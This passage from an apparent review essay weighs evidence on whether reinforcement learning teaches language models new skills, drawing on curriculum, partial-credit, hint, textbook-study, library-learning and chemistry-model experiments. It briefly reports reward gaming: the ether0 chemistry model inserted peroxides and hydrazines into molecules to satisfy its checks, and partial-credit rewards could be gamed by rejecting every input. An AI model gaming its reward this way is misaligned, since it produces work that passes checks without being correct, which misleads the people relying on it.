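The GSM8K result probably overstates how much reasoning fits into 26 bytes. In another comparison in the paper, which uses results from a different training framework, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so much of the rise from 76% may come from adapting to the prompt and answer format. Harder tests are more informative. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers gave this model 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. For Qwen's specialised mathematics model, training 196 numbers gave only about 29% of the gain from full training.

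The limit on information is therefore severe for learning facts but much milder for learning ways to use what a model already knows. A four-digit melting point takes about 13 bits, so a thousand of them take about 13,000. A habit such as checking each result before moving on applies to every problem, so a model has to learn it only once.

### Easier tasks first

A model that has never solved a task can get the information it needs to solve it from its own continued search, from the person who designs the tasks and rewards, or from a stronger model. If a stronger model wrote the solution and reinforcement learning then made it reliable, the skill came from distillation. Reinforcement learning taught the skill if the model found the solution itself, even if a designer arranged the tasks to make that likely.

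A curriculum arranges tasks from easy to hard. In the five-step example, the model solves a task that needs only one of the steps 10% of the time, so 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once the model performs the single steps reliably, it can start to learn tasks with two or three steps, and eventually the full task. This works only if practice with short tasks carries over to long ones, which happened only sometimes in the composition experiments.

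*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a curriculum on a task where the model's success rate starts very close to zero. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write a sorting program in a small language that the researchers invented, so the language does not appear in any pretraining text. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a certain colour sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

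The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 128 attempts at each of these 100 test puzzles. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. This is much stronger evidence of a missing ability than 128 failures on a single problem.

The researchers first trained the model on basic puzzles. One copy then practised on a family called REGEX, where the task is to match repeating colour patterns. Another practised on COMPR, where the task is to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. The two families are about equally hard. The copy that practised on REGEX went on to solve nearly all the HAS puzzles, while the success rate of the copy that practised on COMPR stayed low.

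The designer set the order of the tasks, and the model found every solution itself. The result supports the view that reinforcement learning can build a skill from easier ones. It also shows that the easier tasks must share the right steps with the harder one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that suitable tasks do not always exist.

Cai and colleagues report larger-scale results on ordinary mathematics. In each round of their method, the current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times to identify the problems it can barely solve and those just beyond its ability. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the model trains on the solutions by SFT. It then trains with GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level.

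Three rounds of the curriculum raised pass@256 on MATH-500 and two years of AIME by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed most on MATH-500, where ordinary RLVR cut pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% and the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. Qwen3-8B was an exception, since ordinary RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

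The five base models failed all 256 attempts at 538 test problems, and the trained models solved 226 of these at least once. Some of that is luck, but luck would also cause some previously solved problems to become unsolved, and only 38 did.

So the set of problems the models could solve very probably grew, but it is unclear how much of that growth came from reinforcement learning. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions, but the ordinary runs saw none and also lacked the curriculum. Cai and colleagues say the teacher made some problems solvable enough for rewards to work. A run with the same curriculum and no teacher would show whether the model could have found those solutions on its own.

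### Partial credit

A designer can also keep the task and change the reward. If a program has to pass ten tests, nine passes earn the same all-or-nothing reward as none. A reward equal to the share of tests passed lets GRPO favour the better of two failed programs. It also carries more information, up to about 3.5 bits, because it has eleven possible values.

Sun and colleagues tried both rewards on the HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per update and 16 rollouts per puzzle. GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward made no progress. With partial credit, the average share of tests passed rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, but the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%, which is at most about one full solution every 13 updates.

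A plausible cause of the levelling off is that partial credit can reward a strategy that does not lead to a full solution. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct. Once a model has learned such a strategy, improving further may require failing tests it already passes.

The model learned when the researchers started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model ended up solving essentially all the test puzzles. The researchers call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden success after a long period of apparent stagnation.

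The 450 updates involved about 346,000 attempts, so even a success rate well below 1% would have given the model hundreds of correct programs to learn from, which helps explain the jump. The warm-up did the hardest part by moving the model from practically no successes to occasional ones. Because the chances of getting each step right multiply, improvements at each step could account for much of the remaining increase.

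Two additions made the jump happen earlier. In one, the researchers saved correct programs and put up to three of them back into later groups for the same puzzle. In the other, the model also saw which tests it had failed and could try again. However, reusing saved programs slowed the final stage of learning, and showing the failures made training less stable.

This is among the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to do something it could not do before. The designer wrote tests that specify what a correct program must do, but no one showed the model a correct program. Plain GRPO also failed on the same puzzles, so any successes the base model had were too rare for GRPO to reinforce.

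A defender of the sharpening view could still reasonably answer that the model may have known the general method and learned to express it in unfamiliar notation. The prompt explained the language, and recognising a sequence of symbols is a textbook exercise in computer science. Sun and colleagues reply that the language has so few operations that ordinary programming strategies don't carry over. Either way, the model learned to combine skills, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could have learned a missing primitive skill this way.

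On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, partial credit produced a small early improvement, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Partial credit also requires tasks where failed attempts can be meaningfully graded, such as programming, where a program might pass seven tests out of ten. A wrong final answer to a mathematics problem usually doesn't show how close the reasoning came.

### Hints and worked solutions

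Giving the model a partial solution leaves it fewer steps to find. If the partial solution covers the first three of the five steps, the model has to complete only two, which it does 1% of the time instead of 0.001%. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts then contain at least one success. The trainer can shorten the partial solution as the model improves, until the model starts from the question alone. However, the designer or a stronger model has to supply those first steps.

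In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) get hints without a teacher. They use reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split a hard question into easier sub-questions. This copy earns a reward if a solver that sees the sub-questions answers correctly in at least one of several attempts.

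The target model then trains on the original questions, with 32 rollouts for each. When it does badly on a question, it tries again with the sub-questions as hints. The training procedure keeps some of the correct solutions and teaches the model to write them without the hints.

The researchers found that models solve more problems within a given number of attempts when given sub-questions. They conclude that the models already have the necessary knowledge but have trouble combining it. Specific hints improved single-attempt accuracy the most, while vaguer hints most increased the range of problems solved.

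The method gets all its information from a single model's own search and an answer key, so any new skill would come from reinforcement learning. But training cannot start if no set of sub-questions ever leads the solver to a right answer, because then neither the solver nor the copy of the model that writes the sub-questions gets any reward.

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar method in which the guide is a model from an earlier training run. The researchers train a base model by reinforcement learning, then start again from the same base model. In each group of 16 rollouts, the new model generates 15 on its own. In the other rollout, whenever the new model picks a token to which the earlier trained model assigns a much lower probability, the earlier model picks the token instead. Zhang and colleagues used a similar hybrid to locate a trained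 model's important choices. The guided rollout counts only if its answer is right, and the guidance stops after 60 updates.

The paper reports higher accuracy than ordinary training achieves, with fewer updates. Since the guide was trained from the same base model with the same kind of reward, the gain shows that a second run can build on what the first learned. It does not explain how the first run could learn from problems it never solved.

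Complete worked solutions avoid that difficulty. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) first compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sorted 1,000 questions by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains on questions the model already solved at least three times. SFT brought larger gains on those it had never solved, but it also made the model fail some questions it had previously got right.

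Their method, ReLIFT, combines the two. The model trains mainly by reinforcement learning. When every rollout on a question fails, the question goes into a buffer with a worked solution by DeepSeek-R1. Once the buffer contains a full batch, the model takes one SFT step on it. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics tests and one general test:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Worked solutions | GPU hours |
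|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.9 | 0 | 320 |
| SFT | 49.0 | 46,000 | 64 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 8,640 | 508 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6 | 8,640 | 416 |

Accuracy was lower when the researchers filled the buffer with easier questions instead. SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone with a fifth of the compute, so much of the benefit evidently came from R1's solutions.

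Ma and colleagues accept that ReLIFT, as tested, is a form of distillation, though they say people could write the solutions instead. Either way, the model would not have discovered the hard solutions by reinforcement learning. The experiment also provides little evidence about tasks the model could not solve at all, because eight failed attempts are too few to show that a task is one of them.

### Rewards for exploring

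The remaining remedy gives the model a reason to try something different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a bonus for attempts that differ from the others in the same group. They measure the difference inside the model. For each attempt, they average the activations of the model's last layer over all tokens and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, h. The reward is then:

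reward = correctness + β × hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Here β sets the size of the bonus, and Σ, which summarises the directions in which the group's attempts lie, is the sum of h hᵀ over the group plus a small constant λ on the diagonal. Suppose four attempts have lists of length 1 and λ is 1. If three of the lists are identical and the fourth is at right angles to them, the bonus before multiplication by β is 1/4 for each of the three and 1/2 for the fourth.

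With this reward, the advantages in an all-failing group are no longer all zero, because more unusual failures score higher. The model therefore keeps updating, but the bonus contains no information about which unusual attempt is closer to a solution. That information still has to come from the correctness check.

The method widened the range of problems a trained model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a copy trained with plain GRPO solved in 256. Across the three tests in this comparison, the bonus-trained model needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match the GRPO copy's pass@256. It also avoided the usual loss in pass@k at large k.

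The model found everything new in these runs through its own search, so any new solutions would count as taught by reinforcement learning. But the gains are small compared with the problem in the five-step example, where only about one group in 480 would contain a success even if the bonus made successes 13 times as common during training. Tuyls and colleagues note that GRPO makes no progress when a model almost never succeeds, yet they tested the bonus on mathematics problems that the model could often already solve. The HAS puzzles would be a harder test, because plain GRPO stalls on them and partial credit is known to overcome this.

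## Whether a model can master unfamiliar material by studying it

A student can learn a subject from a few textbooks and some practice, then solve problems that none of the books contain. Textbooks state facts and explain methods, so the student doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. If language models could learn this way, they would rely far less on chance to get started on a new subject than they do under reinforcement learning alone.

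A model can study material in two ways. Training on the material makes a lasting change to the model's parameters. The model can also read the material, or notes about it, in its context, which is the text available to it when it answers. Reading doesn't change the parameters, so someone has to supply the text again for the next task.

### Eleven physics textbooks

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test of whether a model can learn from textbooks as a student does. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University, applied several training methods to the same 11 physics textbooks, which contained about 6 million tokens and provided 1,420 exercises with answers and 646 without. They tested the models on 88 hard exercises from the books, which they had removed from the training material along with their solutions, and on 90 problems from six physics and astronomy olympiads.

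Both parts consist of problems that Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, could not solve reliably. It made eight attempts at each candidate problem, and an attempt counted as correct only if every sub-problem was right. It failed all eight attempts on each of the 90 olympiad problems and 73 of the textbook problems. It solved the other 15 textbook problems once each, and the researchers included these to keep the easier subjects represented.

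Each olympiad problem also had to be solvable with what the textbooks teach. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the official solution, listed the laws and techniques used in it, and looked for textbook passages that covered them. It then wrote guidance on which passages to use and in what order, without giving the answer or doing the key calculation. A problem was included in the test only if Qwen3-8B, with this guidance in its prompt, solved it at least once in eight attempts.

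The table gives the percentage of sub-problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Method | Material used | Textbook problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.4 | 56.4 |
| Bonito | Textbook passages | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| GRPO | Exercises with answers | 38.8 | 57.0 |
| GEPA | Exercises with answers | 44.3 | 58.6 |
| ACE | Exercises with answers | 41.9 | 57.3 |
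| TTRL | Exercises without answers | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Intuitor | Exercises without answers | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| R-Zero | None | 39.1 | 58.1 |
| Guidance in the prompt | Passages chosen for each problem | – | 100 |

Bonito turns passages into questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). GEPA and ACE use the exercises to improve the prompt without changing the model's parameters. ACE's prompt is a playbook of formulae, strategies and common mistakes. TTRL and Intuitor use reinforcement learning without an answer key. TTRL rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, and Intuitor rewards the model's own confidence. In R-Zero, one copy of the model invents problems and another learns to solve them.

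GRPO raised the score on textbook problems by 9.5 points, but its 0.6-point gain on olympiad problems is within the noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the methods teach a model what is in the textbooks but not how to use it to solve harder problems.

The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. R-Zero used nothing from the textbooks, yet it gained 9.8 points on the textbook problems, slightly more than GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain could therefore have come from general practice at solving physics problems. GEPA and ACE gained 15.0 and 12.5 points, so their gains are more likely to include something learned from the exercises.

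The experiment is also a weak test of how much a model can learn from a textbook through reinforcement learning. GRPO trained the model only on the exercises, not on the chapters. The run was short, with about 150,000 attempts over about 150 updates, a third as many updates as in the 450-step run by Yue and colleagues.

The reward may have been a bigger problem. To stop the model from gaming a more lenient judge, the researchers used only a rule-based checker to assign rewards. In a later comparison on Qwen3-8B's olympiad answers, the checker accepted only 739 of the 2,492 answers that the full grading procedure marked correct. If it was similarly strict on the training exercises, GRPO treated many correct solutions as failures.

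On whole olympiad problems, scores rose from 0% to 4.1% with GRPO (about four of 90 problems) and to 7.0% with GEPA (about six). These small gains are uncertain because the filter had selected problems that the untrained model failed eight times, and the same model might have solved a few of them on new attempts without any training.

### How much the guidance gave away

The untrained model was guaranteed to score 100% with guidance because the researchers had discarded every olympiad problem on which the guidance did not work. A fairer test used guidance that a second teacher, GLM-5.1, wrote for the same 90 problems. With this guidance, Qwen3-8B solved 56 of the problems completely and 86% of the sub-problems, still far more than it solved after any of the training methods.

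Chen and colleagues call the difference the "guidance gap" and describe it as a failure to internalise what the textbooks contain. But the guidance contained more than the textbooks do. The teacher had seen the official solution and told the model which laws to apply and in what order, and working that out is much of the difficulty of an olympiad problem. The comparison has no condition in which Qwen3-8B searches the textbooks on its own, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge and how much from missing hints.

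The guided result suggests that Qwen3-8B could carry out most of the individual steps. In Qu's terms, its weakness on these problems was mainly in composition, so textbook facts alone would not have fixed it.

The model mostly kept this ability to follow guidance after GEPA, ACE, Intuitor or R-Zero, still solving about 90% of the whole olympiad problems with the original guidance. After Bonito it solved only 23%. The researchers say that fine-tuning on machine-generated questions and answers had made the model less likely to think at length, which also explains its large losses without guidance.

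They tested two other models on the same problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had eight attempts per problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had one because of the cost. The figures are again percentages of sub-problems solved:

| Model and method | Textbook problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama, GRPO | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Llama, guidance in the prompt | – | 46.8 |
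| Opus 4.7 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| Opus 4.7, GEPA | 57.8 | 72.1 |
| Opus 4.7, ACE | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Opus 4.7, EvoSkill | 58.7 | 73.6 |
| Opus 4.7, guidance in the prompt | – | 84.6 |

The researchers interpret these results as confirming the pattern in Qwen3-8B, but Llama showed the opposite pattern. GRPO left its score on the textbook problems unchanged and raised its score on the olympiad problems by 7.9 points. Llama may just have become better at the easy opening parts of long problems, since it completed only 2.6% of the olympiad problems in full.

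The three methods tried on Opus 4.7 changed only its prompt. EvoSkill, for example, writes a folder of reusable instructions. None of the methods helped much, and all of them lowered the score on textbook sub-problems, but the model attempted each of the 88 problems only once, so a difference of several points can easily be chance. A model that already knows university physics probably gains little from notes on it.

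More computing power did not seem to help either. The researchers tracked the textbook scores of five methods on Qwen3-8B as training went on. ACE rose from about 29% to about 40% within 8.5 GPU hours, then stayed there for another 54 hours. GEPA levelled off at 44%, Intuitor and R-Zero peaked near 42% and then declined, and Bonito never improved. GRPO was not among the five, so these results are not evidence that longer reinforcement learning with an answer key would fail.

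StudyBench measures whether studying makes a model better at a familiar subject, not whether it can master a new one. Qwen3-8B had already learned some physics before it studied the 11 textbooks, which are standard works whose content has been public for years. Filtering out the problems it could already solve reliably did not remove that prior knowledge.

### Software libraries the model does not know

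Software libraries are better for testing how well a model learns unfamiliar material, because new ones appear all the time and a computer can check whether code that uses them works. In *Machine Studying*, Li, Battle and Khattab built a test around one large library. The model gets only the library's internal code, without seeing the tasks in advance. It has to teach itself the library's concepts and usage, and is then tested on conceptual questions and programming tasks.

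Li and colleagues count either fewer mistakes or faster answers as a benefit of studying. Speed matters because a model that can search the code during a test may eventually find the right answer without having studied. An expert would find it with much less searching. The study methods they test change the model's weights, its context or the software that runs it.

*SE-Bench* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model an unfamiliar library. Any existing library may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, so the benchmark gives meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, and rewrites the documentation to match. The function for computing a mean, for example, becomes "kocito". A model that can use NumPy can solve the tasks easily once it learns the new names, but it has practically no chance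 of guessing them. Without documentation, Qwen3-8B solved none of the test tasks in 64 attempts each.

During training, the model practised on tasks that need one function each and could consult the documentation while writing its solutions. In the test it had no documentation, and some tasks needed three or more functions. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Training | One function | Several functions |
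|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, documentation left in the training prompts | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, documentation removed from the training prompts | 39.6 | 11.6 |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 17.9 |
| No training, notes from earlier attempts in the prompt | 47.1 | 15.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked only when the researchers deleted the documentation from the prompts before updating the model. When the documentation is left in, the model can copy the names from it instead of remembering them. Reinforcement learning failed in both versions, even though the version with the documentation deleted also trained on solutions that used the right names.

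To find out why, the researchers built a version of reinforcement learning that worked almost exactly like SFT, and it reached 51.0% on tasks with one function. They then put back GRPO's standard parts one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero when they restored either the cap on changes in a token's probability or GRPO's advantages, which are negative for below-average attempts.

As a rough example, suppose the model gives a new name a probability of one in a billion, and the cap lets that probability rise by about 20% per update. Raising it to one in ten would then take about 100 updates that involve this name. The training set has fewer than three tasks per function on average, so the model would have to go through it almost 40 times. The researchers suspect that negative advantages erase weak memories before they become stable, but they don't identify the exact mechanism.

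Reinforcement learning became useful once SFT had taught the model some of the function names. It raised accuracy on single-function tasks by 15 points. In samples of 100 failed attempts, the share caused by calling array methods that don't exist fell from 37% to 10%, because the model now tended to write a plain loop when it was unsure whether a function existed. But reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce errors from misremembered function names or arguments. Similarly, the K2 Team's model made up fewer answers but showed almost no improvement in factual recall.

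In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, reinforcement learning taught a model to write programs in an invented language, but the prompt explained the language on every attempt. The model had to learn how to use the rules without having to remember them. In SE-Bench, the model already knew how to use the functions and lacked only their names. Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to teach a model to work with unfamiliar rules that it can see, but very poor at making it memorise arbitrary ones.

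### Teaching a model to write its own study material

Reinforcement learning could also help indirectly with studying, by teaching a model to write material from which it then learns the facts through SFT. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, one statement might be that construction began around 1924.

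One round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads 50 passages and writes five self-edits for each.
2. For every self-edit, a copy of the model trains on it by SFT.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edit that led to the best score for each passage, so that it writes more like that in future.

The last step uses the same basic method as the rejection fine-tuning in the composition experiments. The researchers also tried GRPO, but training was unstable.

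They ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, using passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on questions about new passages that the model could no longer see. In one test the model studied a single passage at a time, and in the other it studied 200 together:

| Material for SFT | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
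| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing. Training on varied restatements of its content worked better, and reinforcement learning made the restatements more useful. The model had not practised on the test passages, so what it had learned about writing restatements carried over to new material.

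The benefit of reinforcement learning shrank from 7.3 points with one passage to 2.8 points with 200. Some of the benefit came from longer, more detailed self-edits. Asking the model for longer self-edits also helped, and reinforcement learning still added about as much on top of that. A score of 47% is also low for simple passages that the model understands well when it can read them.

SEAL did better on puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the model has to apply it to a new grid. Each self-edit specified how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles by reading the examples in context. Training on the examples led to a correct answer for 20% of self-edits before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after it. However, the researchers tested only eight puzzles, which they had picked because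 the model could solve them with good training settings. The model solved all eight when people chose the settings.

Training with SEAL is also slow. One round for 50 passages involves 750 small training runs, three for each of 250 self-edits, and takes about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Every passage needs a ready-made set of questions, which a new subject may not have. When the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

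In SEAL, the model also doesn't choose its study method freely. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that improves the model, including one that gathers new data. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, and people write the template.

### Reading the material or training on it

For a short period of study, the evidence favours letting the model read the material in context. The clearest comparison of a model with and without its study material comes from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*. They collected functions that 20 Python libraries had added or changed after December 2023, and kept programming tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed three times in a row without documentation. On 348 of these tasks, the results, in percent, were:

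| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| SFT on tasks with other functions | 2.3 | 82.8 |
| RAFT on tasks with other functions | 1.7 | 85.3 |

RAFT fine-tunes models to work with retrieved documents. Neither kind of training covered the functions in the test, so the low scores without documentation are weak evidence about whether a model could memorise them. The right-hand column shows that practice with other new functions made the model better at reading documentation for functions it had never seen.

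The form of the material mattered a great deal. Given only usage examples, the untrained model solved 67.2% of the full set of 1,670 tasks. It solved 50.0% with the function's source code and only 3.2% with a prose description of how the function works, probably because the description leaves out the exact name and arguments. Accuracy also fell from 71.4% to 51.0% when the model had to rely on a search tool to find the right documentation.

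*ReCode* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the same reading skill. Models often use an old version of a function despite a note in the prompt that it has changed. ReCode trains the model to follow such notes rather than store the new version in its parameters. Given the SE-Bench results, this is probably a better use of reinforcement learning than memorisation.

Facts that a model has memorised can also be hard to retrieve. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes small models trained on 67 functions and other public parts of a library newer than their pretraining data. A model with 4 billion parameters learned the training text well enough to predict it, but when asked to name the argument at a given position, it was right only 2.7% of the time. In an easier test, models of three sizes had to pick an argument's true name from a list, where guessing would be right about 11% of the time.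 Training raised their accuracy from 14–19% to 29–38%. But the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same test for Python's standard library fell from 25.0% to 17.9%.

*CL-bench* (2026) argues for giving a model new knowledge in context, because the model can use what it reads immediately, while fine-tuning costs more and may damage what the model already knows. This assumes that the model already has the reasoning skills needed to use the new knowledge. Qwen3-8B seems to have lacked some of these skills on the olympiad problems in StudyBench until it received the guidance on how to proceed.

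A model can also prepare from what it reads, as a student makes notes before an open-book exam. In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 explore a set of files and tools without knowing what the tasks would be. It wrote notes, indexes and small programs for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to use later. When Opus could also draw on a library of study methods, Haiku's average score rose on all six benchmarks. It rose from 0.353 to 0.529 on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and from 0.183 to 0.233 on a set of banking, law and consulting tasks.

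Notes helped Haiku far more than they had helped Opus 4.7 with physics. One likely reason is that Haiku could not have known how an unfamiliar set of files was organised, whereas Opus 4.7 already knew most of the physics. Another is that a stronger model wrote Haiku's notes, so some of the gain resembles distillation through text instead of training. A larger study budget did not reliably produce better notes.

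The study method mattered more. A fixed procedure that sorts documents into a hierarchy of topics raised the score on a collection of about 100,000 documents from 0.197 to 0.471, well above what Opus's own methods achieved. But on three of the other benchmarks, Haiku did slightly worse with this procedure than with no preparation. Neither this study nor the StudyBench tests on Opus 4.7 changed a Claude model's weights, so they provide no evidence about how much a frontier model could learn from new material through reinforcement learning.

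Training on the material does have advantages in some cases. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The models had to learn the pattern from example strings, and fine-tuned models were better at recognising new strings from the same source. Fine-tuning can go over the same examples many times, whereas repeating examples in the context made models that only read them perform worse. The comparison across models was limited to 32 examples in context because some models could not fit more. Together with SEAL's results on ARC, this suggests that training works better when a small model has to learn a pattern from examples, while reading works better when the material states the facts or rules outright.

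Reading is also limited by how much material fits in the context. A context of a million tokens would hold only about a sixth of the 11 physics textbooks, so the model has to search for the right pages. In NovelAPIBench, having to search lowered its score by 20 points. Training may be worth the extra work for a large body of material that a model will use for months. In SE-Bench, the best method for storing new material in the weights was SFT without the documentation, followed by reinforcement learning, but the resulting model still failed more than four out of five tasks that combined several functions.

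## What training on scientific tasks has added and how far it transfers

Developers who train a model for one science usually start with SFT and then use reinforcement learning, the order that worked best in SE-Bench, which makes it hard to tell what each stage added. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a chemistry model from the research organisation FutureHouse. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 biology models to separate the effects of the two stages (*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, 2026). Yin, Qu and colleagues trained models on questions from a mailing list about gene editing (*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025). Ip, Myers and colleagues taught a model to simulate small quantum circuits (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, 2026).

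| Subject | Starting model | Training before RL | Amount of RL | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Mistral-Small, 24 billion parameters | SFT on 14,021 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 | 640,730 problems | Right format and an answer that passes a check |
| Biology | Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion), Gemma 4 E2B | SFT on the same task | Up to 20,000 problems per task | Right disease or gene, or overlap with a protein's known functions |
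| Gene editing | Instruction-tuned models, mostly 1.5 to 9 billion | None | 2,671 questions | 2 points for the right option, 1 for the format |
| Quantum circuits | Qwen3-8B | SFT on 150,000 solutions, a third of them for circuits | 641 or 1,152 updates | Right format and probabilities close to the true ones |

Only the gene-editing study compared its models over many attempts per question, with a maximum of 16. In the other three studies, a rise in accuracy could therefore be sharpening.

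### One chemistry question in detail

ether0 reads and writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The training problems cover 18 kinds of task, such as proposing a reaction that makes a given molecule, or changing a molecule so that it dissolves more easily.

In one kind of task, ether0 has to work out a compound's structure from its molecular formula and some background on the organism it came from. The answer to one test question was azaleatin, a plant pigment with the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₇. Azaleatin has one more carbon and two more hydrogens than quercetin, a much more common pigment. In its rollout, ether0 tried several ideas, abandoned some, checked its work and settled on quercetin with an extra methyl group. It seems not to have learned the name azaleatin, because it made up the name "quercetin-C" and kept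 using it. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and two other general models got the question wrong.

The reward for such an answer takes three steps:

1. A program checks the format. An answer in the wrong format gets 0.
2. It checks that the proposed molecule has the required formula.
3. It lists the small fragments in the proposed and true structures, and divides the number they share by the number found in either. A similarity of at least 0.7 counts as correct, because the formula and the background do not fully determine the structure.

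In the first round of reinforcement learning, an answer with the right formula but the wrong structure received a reward of 0.5. Suppose one of six rollouts is correct, two have only the formula right and three are wrong. The advantages are then +1.79 for the correct answer, +0.45 for each answer with only the right formula and −0.89 for each wrong answer. With an all-or-nothing reward, the answers with only the right formula would have received −0.45, so training would have made them less likely.

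SFT taught the model little chemistry. R1, which wrote the training examples, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. The team kept its wrong answers because they wanted SFT only to teach the model to reason at length and answer in SMILES. After SFT, accuracy on many tasks was still very low, and reinforcement learning then raised it on all of them. The team trained seven specialist models, used about 186,000 of their attempts to train a single model by SFT, and then trained that model with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

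In an early experiment without SFT, the model went from no successes to correct answers on the task of proposing a reaction through reinforcement learning alone. If that run used the same all-or-nothing reward as the later ones, the model must have produced some valid reactions on its own before it could improve. These successes may have been so rare that the skill was, for practical purposes, a missing composition, or they may have been common enough to appear in a few hundred attempts. Narayanan and colleagues did not sample Mistral repeatedly, so their results don't show which is true.

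Pretraining probably supplied much of ether0's knowledge of chemistry. ether0 predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after seeing 46,000 training examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised model that starts with no knowledge of chemistry, reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. When the ether0 team retrained Molecular Transformer on ether0's set of about 60,000 reactions, its accuracy never exceeded 30%.

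ether0 did best where the model has to build something. On open-ended tasks it beat all the general models in the comparison and four human experts, who had no reference tools. On multiple-choice questions about measured properties, such as toxicity or smell, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. A measured property is a fact that the model cannot easily derive, so this fits the pattern in which reinforcement learning improves the use of knowledge more than it adds facts. But only about 16,000 of the 640,730 problems were of this type, and the team suspects that the shortage of questions held the model back.

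The model also learned to exploit the reward. It put peroxides into molecules to reach the required number of oxygen atoms, and added hydrazines to make them more soluble. The team responded by accepting only molecules whose rings and small groups of atoms all occur in known compounds. This excluded many nonsensical molecules, but it also meant the model could never earn a reward for a molecule with a new kind of ring.

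Anyone with a base model could now run the missing test by counting the model's successes over a few thousand attempts per problem before training starts. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a free software framework that provides the ether0 tasks as a ready-made training environment and runs on anything from one GPU to hundreds of machines.

### Biology and unfamiliar cases

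The biology models combine a language model with a second model trained on DNA, gene activity or proteins. The second model stays fixed and turns its data into lists of numbers, which a small trainable layer converts into a form the language model can take as input.

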